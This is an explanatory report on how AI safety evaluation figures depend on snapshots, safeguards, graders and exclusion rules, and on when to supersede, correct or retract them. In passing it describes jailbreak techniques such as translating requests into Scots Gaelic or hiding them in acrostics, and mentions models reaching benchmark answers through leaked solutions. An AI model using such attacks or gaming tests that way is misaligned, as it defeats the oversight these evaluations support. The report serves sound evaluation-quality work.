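# Versioning, Re-auditing and Retracting AI Safety Evaluation Results

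## What a published safety figure rests on

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour, and publish the results in a document called a system card, usually when they release the model. Some of those results change later because the company improves the test, finds a fault in it, or comes to doubt that it measured what mattered. Someone then has to decide whether the old number needs a new version, a correction or a retraction, and whether the conclusions based on it still hold.

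Suppose a system card contains the sentence "The model complied with 4% of harmful requests." Another tester could honestly get 1% or 10% from the same model.

### The parts of the figure

In a published safety result, "the model" means one snapshot, a fixed version of a model that may have dozens. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, most results come from the final snapshot. However, the experts who probed for help with biological weapons mostly used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which lacked the usual safeguards, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. Anthropic was more cautious still with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and counted the highest score that any snapshot had reached (*System Card*, 2026). A figure for a dangerous capability may therefore describe a snapshot that customers never used.

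A safety figure also depends on the safeguards in place during the test. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different protections around it. Even a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before a conversation, can act as a safeguard. When Anthropic sent harmful requests to Fable 5.1, 94.67% of the responses were harmless without a system prompt, and 99.53% were harmless with the system prompt of the consumer product claude.ai. The same snapshot therefore failed on either 5.33% or 0.47% of requests, an elevenfold difference. Neither figure includes the effect of the filters that Anthropic runs on live traffic.

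In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue for reporting test results both with and without safeguards. A test without safeguards shows what an attacker could gain by breaking them, and a test with safeguards shows whether they hold. The researchers could not get unprotected models, so they used innocuous-looking chemistry questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% correctly, so on this test alone they would have looked equally risky. When the researchers rewrote the questions as an attacker might ask them, GPT-4o complied half the time and o1 less than 15% of the time.

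The "harmful requests" are the test's items. Anthropic's items cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, came from one area, illegal substances, so the two models would have looked closer with fewer questions about drugs. The choice of languages also affects the result, which is why *EvalCards* (2025), a proposed format for evaluation reports, includes a list of the languages the testers used.

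The result also depends on how the test items are presented to the model. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one well-known automated attack against one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and varied only details on which competent researchers might reasonably choose differently: the template that formats the conversation, the filter on the attack's characters, and the model's numerical precision. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, but fell to 47% when they left out the system message. For models that act as agents, the result also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and runs it through a task. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Opus 4.6 scored 83.73% working alone and 86.57% in a scaffold that let it direct a team of copies of itself.

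The figure can also depend on how many times an attacker tries each request. If every request had an independent 4% chance of getting through on each try, an attacker with ten tries would succeed with 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%, of requests. If the model instead always complied with the same 4% of requests, the attacker would still succeed with only 4% after ten tries. The invented sentence is compatible with either case. Beyer and colleagues list mixing single-trial and many-trial results among the field's common faults.

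A grader decides which responses count as "complied". The grader may be a person, a program or another language model, which is then called a judge. Anthropic describes its own grading as deliberately conservative. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose but explained how to make an injection safer, and such responses often counted as failures because they included procedural detail. A more lenient grader would have produced a better figure from the same answers. Graders of every kind also make plain mistakes.

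Exclusion rules determine which runs count toward a score. Outside testers had to choose such a rule in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards pass flagged requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis included the substitute's answers in Fable 5's score. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the substitute's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Both rules are defensible, but the resulting scores measure different things.

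Finally, the figure is a statistical estimate. Suppose the 4% stands for 6 compliant answers to 150 requests. Beyer and colleagues recommend that testers publish the uncertainty around such results, which they compute with the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its lower end is the true rate at which six or more compliant answers would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which six or fewer would. For 6 out of 150, the interval runs from about 1.5% to 8.5%, so another model with a published 7% might well be no worse. The real uncertainty is larger, because a model's answers vary from run to run and real attackers do not draw their requests from the test set.

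The instrument is everything in this inventory that shapes the result, except the tested model and its safeguards. It consists of the items, prompts, scaffold, grader, exclusion rules and statistical analysis.

### Four events that look alike

A reader who returns after a year and finds a different number, or a different interpretation of the same number, can easily mistake one kind of change for another.

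Sometimes a model changes after its safety figures are published but keeps its name. In October 2025 OpenAI updated the default model in ChatGPT to respond better to people in distress, and reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. The product was still called GPT-5, so OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two dated versions, the one from 15 August and the October update. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) accompanied a similar update to two models, which also kept their names. The older figures remain true of the older versions, but a reader who looks them up by product name will apply them to the wrong model.

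In other cases, the test changes while the model stays the same. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about viruses that include images, so that newer models could use their settings for longer reasoning. Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 on the old version to 0.55 on the new one, and Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their ranking. Anthropic does not consider the shifts meaningful, which seems fair here because both models score far above the expert average of 0.221 on either version.

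When failures are rare, a small change in the harmless response rate can be a large relative change in the failure rate. Anthropic originally reported a harmless response rate of 99.64% for Opus 4.6. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the appendix to the later Claude Mythos Preview card, puts the rate for Opus 4.6 at about 99.2%. The published failure rate for Opus 4.6 therefore roughly doubled, from 0.36% to about 0.8%. Between the two reports, Anthropic added a category of requests about illegal and controlled substances. It also rearranged other categories, so the new items may not explain the whole difference.

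An error in the instrument is different from a change of instrument, though the line between them is not always sharp. Anthropic screens BrowseComp results for answers that a model reached by unintended routes, such as finding a leaked solution. In March 2026, a better screening program flagged three such answers from Opus 4.6 that the original program had missed. Anthropic marked them as incorrect, and the best single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. This counts as an error because the original program was meant to catch exactly these answers, although one could also call the better program a new instrument.

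Finally, the interpretation of a result can change even when the count is correct. Anthropic uses a test in which a model designs DNA fragments that should assemble into a virus and also evade DNA suppliers' screening. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic published that result, but it now doubts that the score is a good measure of whether the designs would work in a laboratory, because the automatic grading can reject valid approaches and pass designs that would never yield a functional virus. The company now treats the score as a weaker sign of danger and plans to drop the test.

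A new release typically brings both a new model snapshot and a revised evaluation, so a reader who sees only the new model's score cannot tell how much of the change from the previous score is due to each.

### Four remedies

*Supersession* means replacing a figure with one from a newer instrument, while the old figure stays valid for the old instrument. It is the normal response when an instrument has changed but the earlier version had nothing wrong with it. Anthropic did this with an automated test in which one AI model tries to trick another into offensive hacking. Anthropic removed two tasks that had stopped working, added seven, switched the check for cheating to a newer model and set the number of runs at eight per model. It then ran the revised test on Fable 5.1 and three older models so that all four scores came from the same instrument.

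A *correction* is a notice that a figure was wrong by its own stated method, together with the right value, as in the BrowseComp change. The mistake may also be in the label, and a sound measurement under the wrong model's name misleads readers as much as a wrong measurement does. Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on several charts in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publishing it.

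An *expression of concern* is a notice that a result is in doubt and is being checked. It is appropriate when a company has found a possible fault but does not yet know how much it matters.

A *retraction* is a notice that a claim no longer has adequate support and that nobody should rely on it. In a very small example, Anthropic removed a quotation from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview a day after publication, because the words had come from Opus 4.6 and there was no correct version to replace them with.

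Suppose the company behind the invented 4% figure discovers that its grader mistook some compliant answers for refusals. Until it knows how many, the figure needs an expression of concern. If the company kept the transcripts, the stored records of what the model received and wrote, it can score them again, find that the rate was really 6%, and issue a correction. If it lost the transcripts and can no longer run the snapshot, it cannot find the right value and should retract the figure. If the grader had worked properly and the company had only added harder requests, it would just need to mark the old figure as superseded.

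If the model changes, none of these is needed as long as the old figure is labeled with the snapshot it was measured on. The new snapshot needs its own figure.

A change of interpretation is more awkward, because a figure can remain accurate after it stops supporting the claim built on it. "The model complied with 4% of harmful requests" may still be true but no longer justify saying that the model is safe to release. In that case the figure can stay, with a note, and the claim needs to be narrowed or retracted. A company can also correct a figure from 4% to 4.2% without changing any of its conclusions.

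### Why safety claims carry more weight than rankings

Safety figures feed into decisions about whether to release a model and how closely to guard it, whereas a faulty leaderboard score puts models in the wrong order and leads some customers to pick a slightly worse product. At Anthropic, specialist teams tested Opus 4.6 for dangerous capabilities and wrote a report, which a separate team criticised. The chief executive and a designated officer then decided which standard of protection the release required. OpenAI sorts its models into risk tiers. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) placed two sibling models in the "Critical" tier for cybersecurity but only one of them in the "High" tier for AI self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported.

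Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover all of its models together and appear on their own schedule. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its rating of the risk from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, on eight numbered claims. One claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, rests partly on test scores. A fault in one of those tests can affect the claim and, through it, the rating.

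Outside evaluators offer limited protection. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, assessed Mythos 5.1 before release. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on background information about earlier models and on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. An undetected error in those scores could have ended up in both Anthropic's assessment and METR's.

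The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the ratings depend only loosely on the figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by feel, and asks what higher number would have crossed the next biological threshold. Much of this criticism is fair. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out the next level of risk from automated AI research, so it relied on a staff survey and qualitative impressions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a harmless response rate slightly below that of Opus 5, while the rating for misalignment risk stayed at "low". Anthropic had raised that rating from "very low" in August because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

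An error in a score can matter even when the score is only loosely tied to the final rating. On one long virology task, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. The update to the Virology Capabilities Test shifted the scores of unchanged models by 0.03 or 0.04, and a drop of that size would have put Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The drop would probably have changed nothing, because Anthropic was already treating its recent models as able to help with known biological weapons. But readers can work that out only because Anthropic published the threshold, the score and the precaution together. If a company publishes only the score and the final rating, outsiders can't tell whether a corrected score should change the rating.

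## How a new grader changes a score when the model has not changed

A tester can replace the grader without changing or rerunning the tested model. The new grader scores some of the stored transcripts differently from the old one, which changes the published failure rate.

### The arithmetic of grader error

Return to the invented model that complied with 4% of harmful requests, and suppose that 4% is the true rate, the one a perfect grader would find. A real grader misses some compliant answers and flags some harmless ones. Its sensitivity (se) is the share of compliant answers that it flags, and its specificity (sp) is the share of harmless answers that it passes. If the true rate is p, the grader correctly flags a fraction se·p of all answers and wrongly flags a further (1 − sp)(1 − p). The reported rate q is the sum:

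q = se·p + (1 − sp)(1 − p)

In this example, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 40 are harmful and 960 are harmless. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 36 of the harmful answers and about 10 of the harmless ones, giving a score of 4.56%. A grader with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 38 harmful answers and 48 harmless ones, giving a score of 8.6%. The second grader catches more of the harmful answers, but more than half of its flags are false alarms.

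Specificity matters more than sensitivity here because there are 24 harmless answers for every compliant one. A one-point change in specificity moves the reported rate by 0.96 percentage points, while a one-point change in sensitivity moves it by 0.04. Even if a model never complies, a grader with 95% specificity will produce a failure rate of about 5%.

A grader's false positives inflate the measured attack success rate more when an attacker gets several tries, as Beyer and colleagues point out. If the grader has 99% specificity and its errors are independent, a model that refuses every time will still be marked as complying at least once in ten tries on about 9.6% of requests (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

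A tester who knows the grader's error rates can work backwards to the true rate:

p = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

Both 4.56% and 8.6% then come out as 4%, the true value of p. If se and sp add up to 1, the denominator is zero. Such a grader flags compliant and harmless answers equally often, so its output carries no information about p.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it, which testers usually estimate from a sample of answers that people have checked by hand. If the grader wrongly flagged two of 200 harmless answers in that sample, its estimated specificity is 99%, but the Clopper–Pearson interval for its false-alarm rate runs from 0.12% to about 3.6%. With a reported rate of 4.56% and a sensitivity of 90%, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from about 1.1% to 4.9%, before allowing for uncertainty in the sensitivity. The formula can also give a negative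 rate. If a grader with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity reports 4%, the corrected rate is −1.1%, which means that the grader had a lower false-alarm rate on these answers than on the validation sample.

A larger sample doesn't help if the grader's error rates differ from one model to another. Suppose two models both comply with 4% of requests, but the first refuses in a single line and the second discusses the request at length before declining. A grader with 90% sensitivity might have 99% specificity on the first model and 95% on the second, and would report compliance rates of 4.56% and 8.4%. If the tester corrects both using the error rates from the first model, the corrected figures are 4% and 8.3%, even though both true rates are 4%.

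If a grader's error rates are the same for every model, the models stay in the right order, because q rises with p for any grader better than chance. So when a new grader reverses the order of two models by more than sampling noise can explain, at least one of the graders has error rates that differ between the two models.

### What happens when the judge is upgraded

Many graders are now language models, and their makers replace them every few months. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common belief that newer judges are harsher. They preregistered the prompts, analysis code and main tests before each stage's results came in. Three pairs of open models scored the same 348 research proposals, drawn from submissions to machine-learning conferences. The study later added two pairs of commercial models, for a total of 14,882 judge calls.

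Forty-eight of the proposals formed an anchor set, including some that human reviewers had found sound and some they had found flawed. The other 300 were the pool. The shifts below are in standard deviations of the scores, and the last two columns are for a pipeline that selects the top 30% of proposals.

| Upgrade | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Change in selected set | Part beyond re-running the same version |
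|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter, possibly zero | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The belief was wrong as a general rule. Among the commercial pairs, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's larger "pro" model was more lenient than its "flash" model. The gap between versions barely changed when Zhang and Yang gave both the same facts about each proposal, so it did not come simply from newer judges knowing more.

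The average shift also hid the worst problem, which was that Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score. It still wrote a different justification for each proposal and listed more defects for flawed proposals than for sound ones, so only the final score had become uninformative. A reworded prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the same model still distinguished good from bad in a set of code reviews. Most of the 59% turnover in the selected set wasn't due to the upgrade. The older version was so erratic that rerunning it would have changed much of the selection anyway.

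Zhang and Yang sort these failures into three classes by what a tester can do about them. In an *origin* failure, every score moves by about the same amount, and the tester can calibrate the new scores against the old. In an *order* failure, the ranking of items changes, and the tester has to score everything again because no formula can recover the new order from the old scores. In a *resolution* failure, the judge no longer distinguishes between items, and the tester shouldn't use that judge. The Qwen upgrade was mainly an origin failure and the Mistral upgrade a resolution failure.

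Gemma failed on order, although its average score on the pool hardly changed. The new version was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. A safety team that compared only two judges' average scores would miss this.

About 200 judge calls on anchors were enough to tell the classes apart. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds for this check after seeing most of their data, which makes it weaker evidence, but they then kept the thresholds fixed for the two commercial pairs.

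*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found larger and equally inconsistent shifts among judges that score student essays. In this preregistered audit, 12 judges each scored 977 Brazilian exam essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five upgrades shifted the scores by more than chance would explain. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 raised scores by 45 points, and upgrading from 4.5 to 4.6 lowered them by 133, or 13% of the scale. If a school had made the second upgrade between grading two year groups of equal ability, the later group would have scored much lower.

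Judges are usually checked by their correlation with human scores, which revealed little of these differences. All 12 correlations lay between 0.47 and 0.56, even though the judges' average scores differed by up to 219 points. Sunkavalli therefore tested a monitor that scores the same few essays with both versions of a judge and compares the two scores for each essay. With 20 essays, it would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The fifth shift was only 19 points and needed about 100 essays.

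Calibration against 100 human-scored essays removed almost all of the false 133-point decline. It did much less to correct the scores of individual essays, where the typical error across the judges fell only from 191 to 160 points.

Midway through the study, the provider restricted Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model. The model had finished scoring the Brazilian essays but could not score the English ones that came next, and all 12 of Sunkavalli's routine check essays failed. A tester can run a paired comparison of an old and a new judge only while both are available.

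These two studies concern research proposals and essays, and their numbers shouldn't be applied to safety tests. Zhang and Yang's own Mistral result changed completely between proposals and code reviews. The studies still give a reason to check a new judge's effect on scores, because knowing that the judge was newer did not predict the direction or kind of shift.

### How reliable safety judges are

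The 2026 studies of safety judges mostly vary the judge's instructions or compare different judges, and they find similar instability. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected six models' answers to the 400 harmful requests in *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a public safety benchmark. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then graded the same answers under 12 differently worded prompts, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt.

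Some of the prompts told the judge to check each claim in an answer separately, and others asked for one overall verdict. Some also gave the judge an expert persona. These design differences affected scores less than wording did. Among prompts of the same design, rewording alone moved DeepSeek V3's score by up to 20.1 points. One set of prompts was consistently harsher, and its expert versions described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator", a seemingly minor change.

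Most of the headline range comes from copyright. Requests for copyrighted text make up a quarter of the items, and the share of answers judged harmful on them varied by 39.6 points depending on the judge's prompt. That alone shifts the average across the six models by about 10 points, while the other six categories together could shift it by less than 3. The range was 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and zero for harassment, where the judge flagged no answers under any prompt. The wording of the judge's prompt therefore matters most in categories where people would also disagree about what counts as harm.

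The rankings changed less than the rates. DeepSeek V3 almost always ranked as the least safe model and MiniMax M2 as the safest, but the models in between often changed places. For example, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped order between at least two of the prompts in 84% of Zhang's statistical resamples. By the earlier argument about constant error rates, such swaps suggest rewording changed the judge's errors more for some models than for others. Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell from the study which of the 12 prompts was most accurate.

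In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tried to separate the effect of rewording a policy from the effect of changing its standard. Their judges read transcripts of AI agents at work and decided whether each agent had broken a written safety policy. The researchers rewrote the policy, and three people checked that each version meant to be equivalent kept the same duties, exceptions and thresholds. They also ran each judge several times on the unchanged policy to measure how often its verdicts changed without any rewording. GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts differed in 6.8% of comparisons between identical runs, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

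Equivalent rewrites of the policy changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that background rate. The most disruptive rewrite only moved the policy's exceptions from the middle of the text to the front. In one transcript, an agent correctly refused an illegal request. The judge called this unsafe on every run before the exceptions were moved and safe afterward, although none of them applied to the case. Changed verdicts can cancel out, so 9.1% is not the change in the failure rate. But this cancelling doesn't help someone who relies on an individual verdict to decide whether an agent did something dangerous.

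The judges did respond to the content of the policy. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, also followed that change, and it was no less stable under equivalent rewrites than when it was rerun with the same policy. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", because 31% of the verdicts it changed under equivalent rewrites were on clear cases. That seems harsh, since ordinary run-to-run variation could account for those changes. Better models may well fix much of the sensitivity to wording, though results from one strong judge are limited evidence.

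Even a stable judge can be wrong more often on some material than on the rest, and the correction formula fails when that happens. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same answers to two groups of questions. The judges agreed fairly closely on violence, crime and self-harm, but diverged on automated decisions and on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most answers in those fields unsafe on the ground that a model shouldn't give such advice at all. Statistical correction can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about which standard to apply.

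A judge's accuracy also depends on the attack. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safety judges on Chinese questions and answers, many disguised by tricks such as acrostics. No judge both caught the most unsafe answers and raised the fewest false alarms. All seven caught fewer unsafe answers when the request involved an acrostic. A low reported failure rate under that attack could therefore mean that the model resisted it or that the judge missed unsafe answers. The exact error rates are somewhat uncertain because a panel of models produced the reference labels and human experts audited only samples.

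### HarmBench as published and as run in HELM Safety

Two reports can also use different graders under the same benchmark name. The original *HarmBench* tests how well automated attacks work. An attack program rewrites each harmful request to get past the model's defences, and a grader then decides whether the model did what the request asked. For most requests, the grader is Llama 2 13B, a small open model that the researchers trained for the purpose. For copyright requests, it is a program that checks the output for matches with the protected text. The researchers preferred an open grader because a commercial one can change without notice or disappear within a year, as Claude Sonnet 4 later did in Sunkavalli's study.

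HELM Safety is a collection of safety benchmarks run by researchers at Stanford. Its main HarmBench score comes from plain requests with no attack added (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024, *HELM Safety*). Two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, grade each answer, and HELM averages their scores. A high score means a safe model, which is the reverse of the attack success rate used in the original HarmBench.

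The attacks change scores a lot even when the graders stay the same. Kaiyom and colleagues ran nine models on a second version of the test, with attack text added to the requests, and scores fell by 26% on average. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 0.898 to 0.602 and GPT-4o mini from 0.849 to 0.765, so GPT-4o mini scored higher on the second version. A reader who didn't know which version each "HarmBench score" came from could reasonably conclude that either model was safer.

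HELM chose its graders partly because some other candidates refused to grade harmful material. On one weak model's answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned a usable grade only 72.8% of the time, while GPT-4o graded every answer. Graders are most likely to refuse the worst answers, so a tester who dropped the ungraded ones would make the weakest models look safer than they are.

Other pages reuse the short name "HarmBench" for HELM's version. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page of detailed results, explains that its data come from HELM and that the original uses 16 attack methods and a different grader. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives HELM's version number but labels a row of its table just "HarmBench", with 0.98 for GPT-5 and 0.40 for Grok 4. Anyone who copies that row without the page's title will lose the information that these scores come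 from plain requests and HELM's own judges, and therefore can't be compared with a success rate from the original benchmark.

### StrongREJECT and the older jailbreak claims

Some graders fail in a simpler way, by counting any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker. This was common in early research on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and papers often claimed success rates near 100%. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had reportedly worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. GPT-4 did not refuse, but its answers were mostly vague or incoherent and did not explain how to build a bomb.

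The researchers then paid five people to rate how much each answer would help an attacker, and compared 1,361 of these ratings with scores from earlier automatic graders. On a scale from 0 to 1, a grader that searched for refusal phrases scored answers 0.48 too high on average. Several graders based on language models scored them 0.15 to 0.35 too high. HarmBench's grader, released at about the same time, had a bias of only 0.01.

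Their own grader, StrongREJECT, gives an answer zero if the model refused. Otherwise it averages two ratings, one for how specific the answer is and one for how convincing:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The old scores were exaggerated partly because jailbreaks that made models more willing to answer also tended to make their answers worse, and a grader that checks only for refusal doesn't measure that drop in quality. Souly and colleagues showed the drop in a model without safety training, which would answer without a jailbreak but gave poorer answers to jailbroken prompts. They found the same pattern when they applied jailbreaks to ordinary exam questions for GPT-4o.

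The models were still vulnerable. A few jailbreaks worked well, and an attacker who could pick the best one for each request got nearly perfect scores.

Later work found problems with the better graders too. Beyer and colleagues scored 5.27 million answers with both HarmBench's grader and a small version of StrongREJECT's. The measured success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models, even though each grader had looked nearly unbiased against human ratings in 2024. A grader with low average bias on one collection of answers can still make large errors on a new attack or model. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from several judges and checking about 100 answers by hand whenever an attack or defence is new. Zhang cites a related result in which small changes in a model's writing style raised a judge's rate of missed harmful answers by as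 much as 0.24.

### A finding that disappeared on re-grading

Researchers still make this mistake. In March 2026, Failure-First, a small research project on how AI systems fail, tested whether safety instructions in the system prompt protect models from attack. It ran ten attack scenarios on three models, once with no defence and once with each of three kinds of safety instruction, producing 120 transcripts. A keyword program graded the transcripts, and the project announced that it had the first evidence that such defences don't work.

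It then re-graded the same transcripts with a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Each row below covers 30 transcripts.

| Safety instruction | Attack success, keyword grader | Attack success, judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 33.3% |
| One line | 40% | 6.7% |
| Five rules | 40% | 3.3% |
| Warning about attacks | 30% | 6.7% |

The keyword program looked for signs of compliance, such as step-by-step formatting and the absence of phrases like "I cannot". Models with safety instructions often discussed the request at length before declining, and the program counted the discussion as compliance. It also counted a success for the attacker when some models refused inside the format the attacker had demanded, for instance by returning valid code whose "action" field contained the word "refuse". Its false alarms were therefore most common where the defences were working, which hid most of the difference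 between defended and undefended models.

Failure-First withdrew three claims. One was that simple instructions have no effect on permissive models, based on a model that had seemed to comply in eight out of ten scenarios with or without them. By the judge's grades, the model complied in one of ten scenarios with no defence, one of ten with the one-line instruction and none of ten with the five rules. The project calls the claim false. The new grades removed the support for the claim, which justified retracting it, but they didn't establish that simple instructions do have an effect. The model complied so rarely without a defence that there was almost no compliance for a defence to reduce.

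The project acknowledges that none of the differences between pairs of conditions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and that the judge is not ground truth either. In another Failure-First case, the faulty grader was a very small language model. It was right on only three of 20 transcripts with known answers, and labelled most transcripts "partial compliance". Re-grading, mostly by hand, raised the rate of full compliance from 30% to 65% and lowered the combined rate of full and partial compliance from 100% to 85%. The faulty grader had therefore made the tested model look safer on the first measure and more dangerous on the second.

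## What to record behind each figure

Failure-First could re-grade its 120 transcripts because it had kept them and could identify the program that scored them. A provenance record lists the exact versions and settings that produced a figure. It makes such checks possible months later, when the people who ran the test may have left.

### A record for an invented test

The record below shows how the company in the invented example could document its 4% figure, which came from 6 compliant answers to 150 requests. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes whenever anyone edits the file. A commit is one saved state of the company's code.

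| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim identifier | REF-014: "complied with 4% of harmful requests" |
| Model snapshot | examplechat-2026-02-20, on the company's own servers |
| Safeguards | Product system prompt on, filters on live traffic off |
| Item set | Refusal set 2.1.0, 152 requests in English, hash 9f3a… |
| Prompts | Each request sent as the user's only message, template hash 41c7… |
| Scaffold | None |
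| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, at most 4,000 tokens, one try per request |
| Judge | examplejudge-2026-01-15, temperature 0, judge prompt 3, hash b02e… |
| Known grader errors | Flagged 36 of 40 harmful answers and passed 198 of 200 harmless ones in a human-checked sample |
| Exclusions | 2 requests that got no reply after three attempts |
| Analysis code | Commit 7d19ac, 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 1.5% to 8.5% |
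| Dates | Run on 3 March 2026, graded on 4 March, published on 12 March |
| Conclusions that rely on it | Release decision, which requires the upper end of the interval to be below 10% |

The same figure may appear in a system card, a risk report and a blog post, described in different words each time. A correction that cites the figure's ID, such as REF-014, applies to all of them.

The interval's upper end of 8.5% satisfies the release rule. But if the two excluded requests would both have produced harmful answers, the count would be 8 out of 152, and the upper end would be 10.1%. A reader can work this out only if the record lists the exclusions. If the record also gives the grader's error rates, a reader can correct the figure for them. With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the reported 4% becomes about 3.4%.

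The last field lets the company trace the effects of a fault. If someone finds a mistake in judge prompt 3, the company can look up every record that lists it and see which decisions relied on those figures.

Much of this record follows *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. The Network recommends keeping full logs of the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, provider, code commit and settings, because the logs may be impossible to interpret without them. Evaluators should also tag each log as a debugging, development or final run. If they improve a prompt by trying it on the test items, their score on those items may be too high, so the Network suggests reserving 20–30% of the items for the reported result. The item-set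 field should then identify the reserved items.

### Why a product name is not a version

OpenAI changed the model behind GPT-5 without changing its name, and the same can happen with the identifiers that programmers use to call a model. Sunkavalli noticed that several identifiers were aliases, which a vendor can redirect to another model. Every judge in that study therefore scored the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, when the day changed and at the end. A jump in those scores would have suggested that the identifier now pointed to a different model. Only the withdrawn Claude Sonnet 4 failed the check.

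Even a dated snapshot can behave differently on different servers. Providers may compress a model's weights or limit how much text it can read, and the Network warns that the same model can have materially different abilities as a result. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, re-ran three models on 14 HELM tests and compared the scores with HELM's official records. On one reasoning test, the official answers from the open model Pythia were blank and scored zero. The new run produced answers that scored low but above zero.

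A tester should record the provider and the date along with the snapshot. A lab that tests its own model can also hash the weights file, which an outsider with only API access can't do.

### What existing version numbers pin down

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source program for running evaluations, writes a log of each run by default. The log includes the versions of the test and the software packages. Testers can also attach their own tags and metadata when they start a run, such as a claim identifier or a list of safeguards.

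A log can still be incomplete or wrong. Inspect lets users edit a log and recompute its scores, and its developers have fixed a bug that let a tested agent's commands bypass the transcript. The log viewer in vitals, an R package that follows Inspect's log format, could at one point show the wrong run's model name and score. It makes sense to hash the log as soon as the run ends, so that later edits can be detected.

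The institute's related collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests, each with a version such as 3-A. Under its *Task Versioning*, the number goes up when a change, such as a new prompt, a different dataset or a bug fix that affects results, could make scores incomparable. The letter goes up when a change, such as a renamed setting, could break other people's scripts. A letter change alone does not affect scores.

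In February 2026, MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, went from version 3-A to 4-B in a week, partly because the maintainers raised the time limit to six minutes per item. If someone tested GPT-4o before the change and GPT-5 after it, some or all of GPT-5's lead could come from the extra time. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* suggests either re-running the old model on the new version or installing the old version and running the new model on that. Both can be expensive, and the first is possible only while the old model is available.

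The task number covers only the collection's own files. It doesn't identify the tested model, and it stays the same if a vendor replaces the judge model behind an alias. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* also gives the software package its own release number, so "version 4" is ambiguous without the name of the test.

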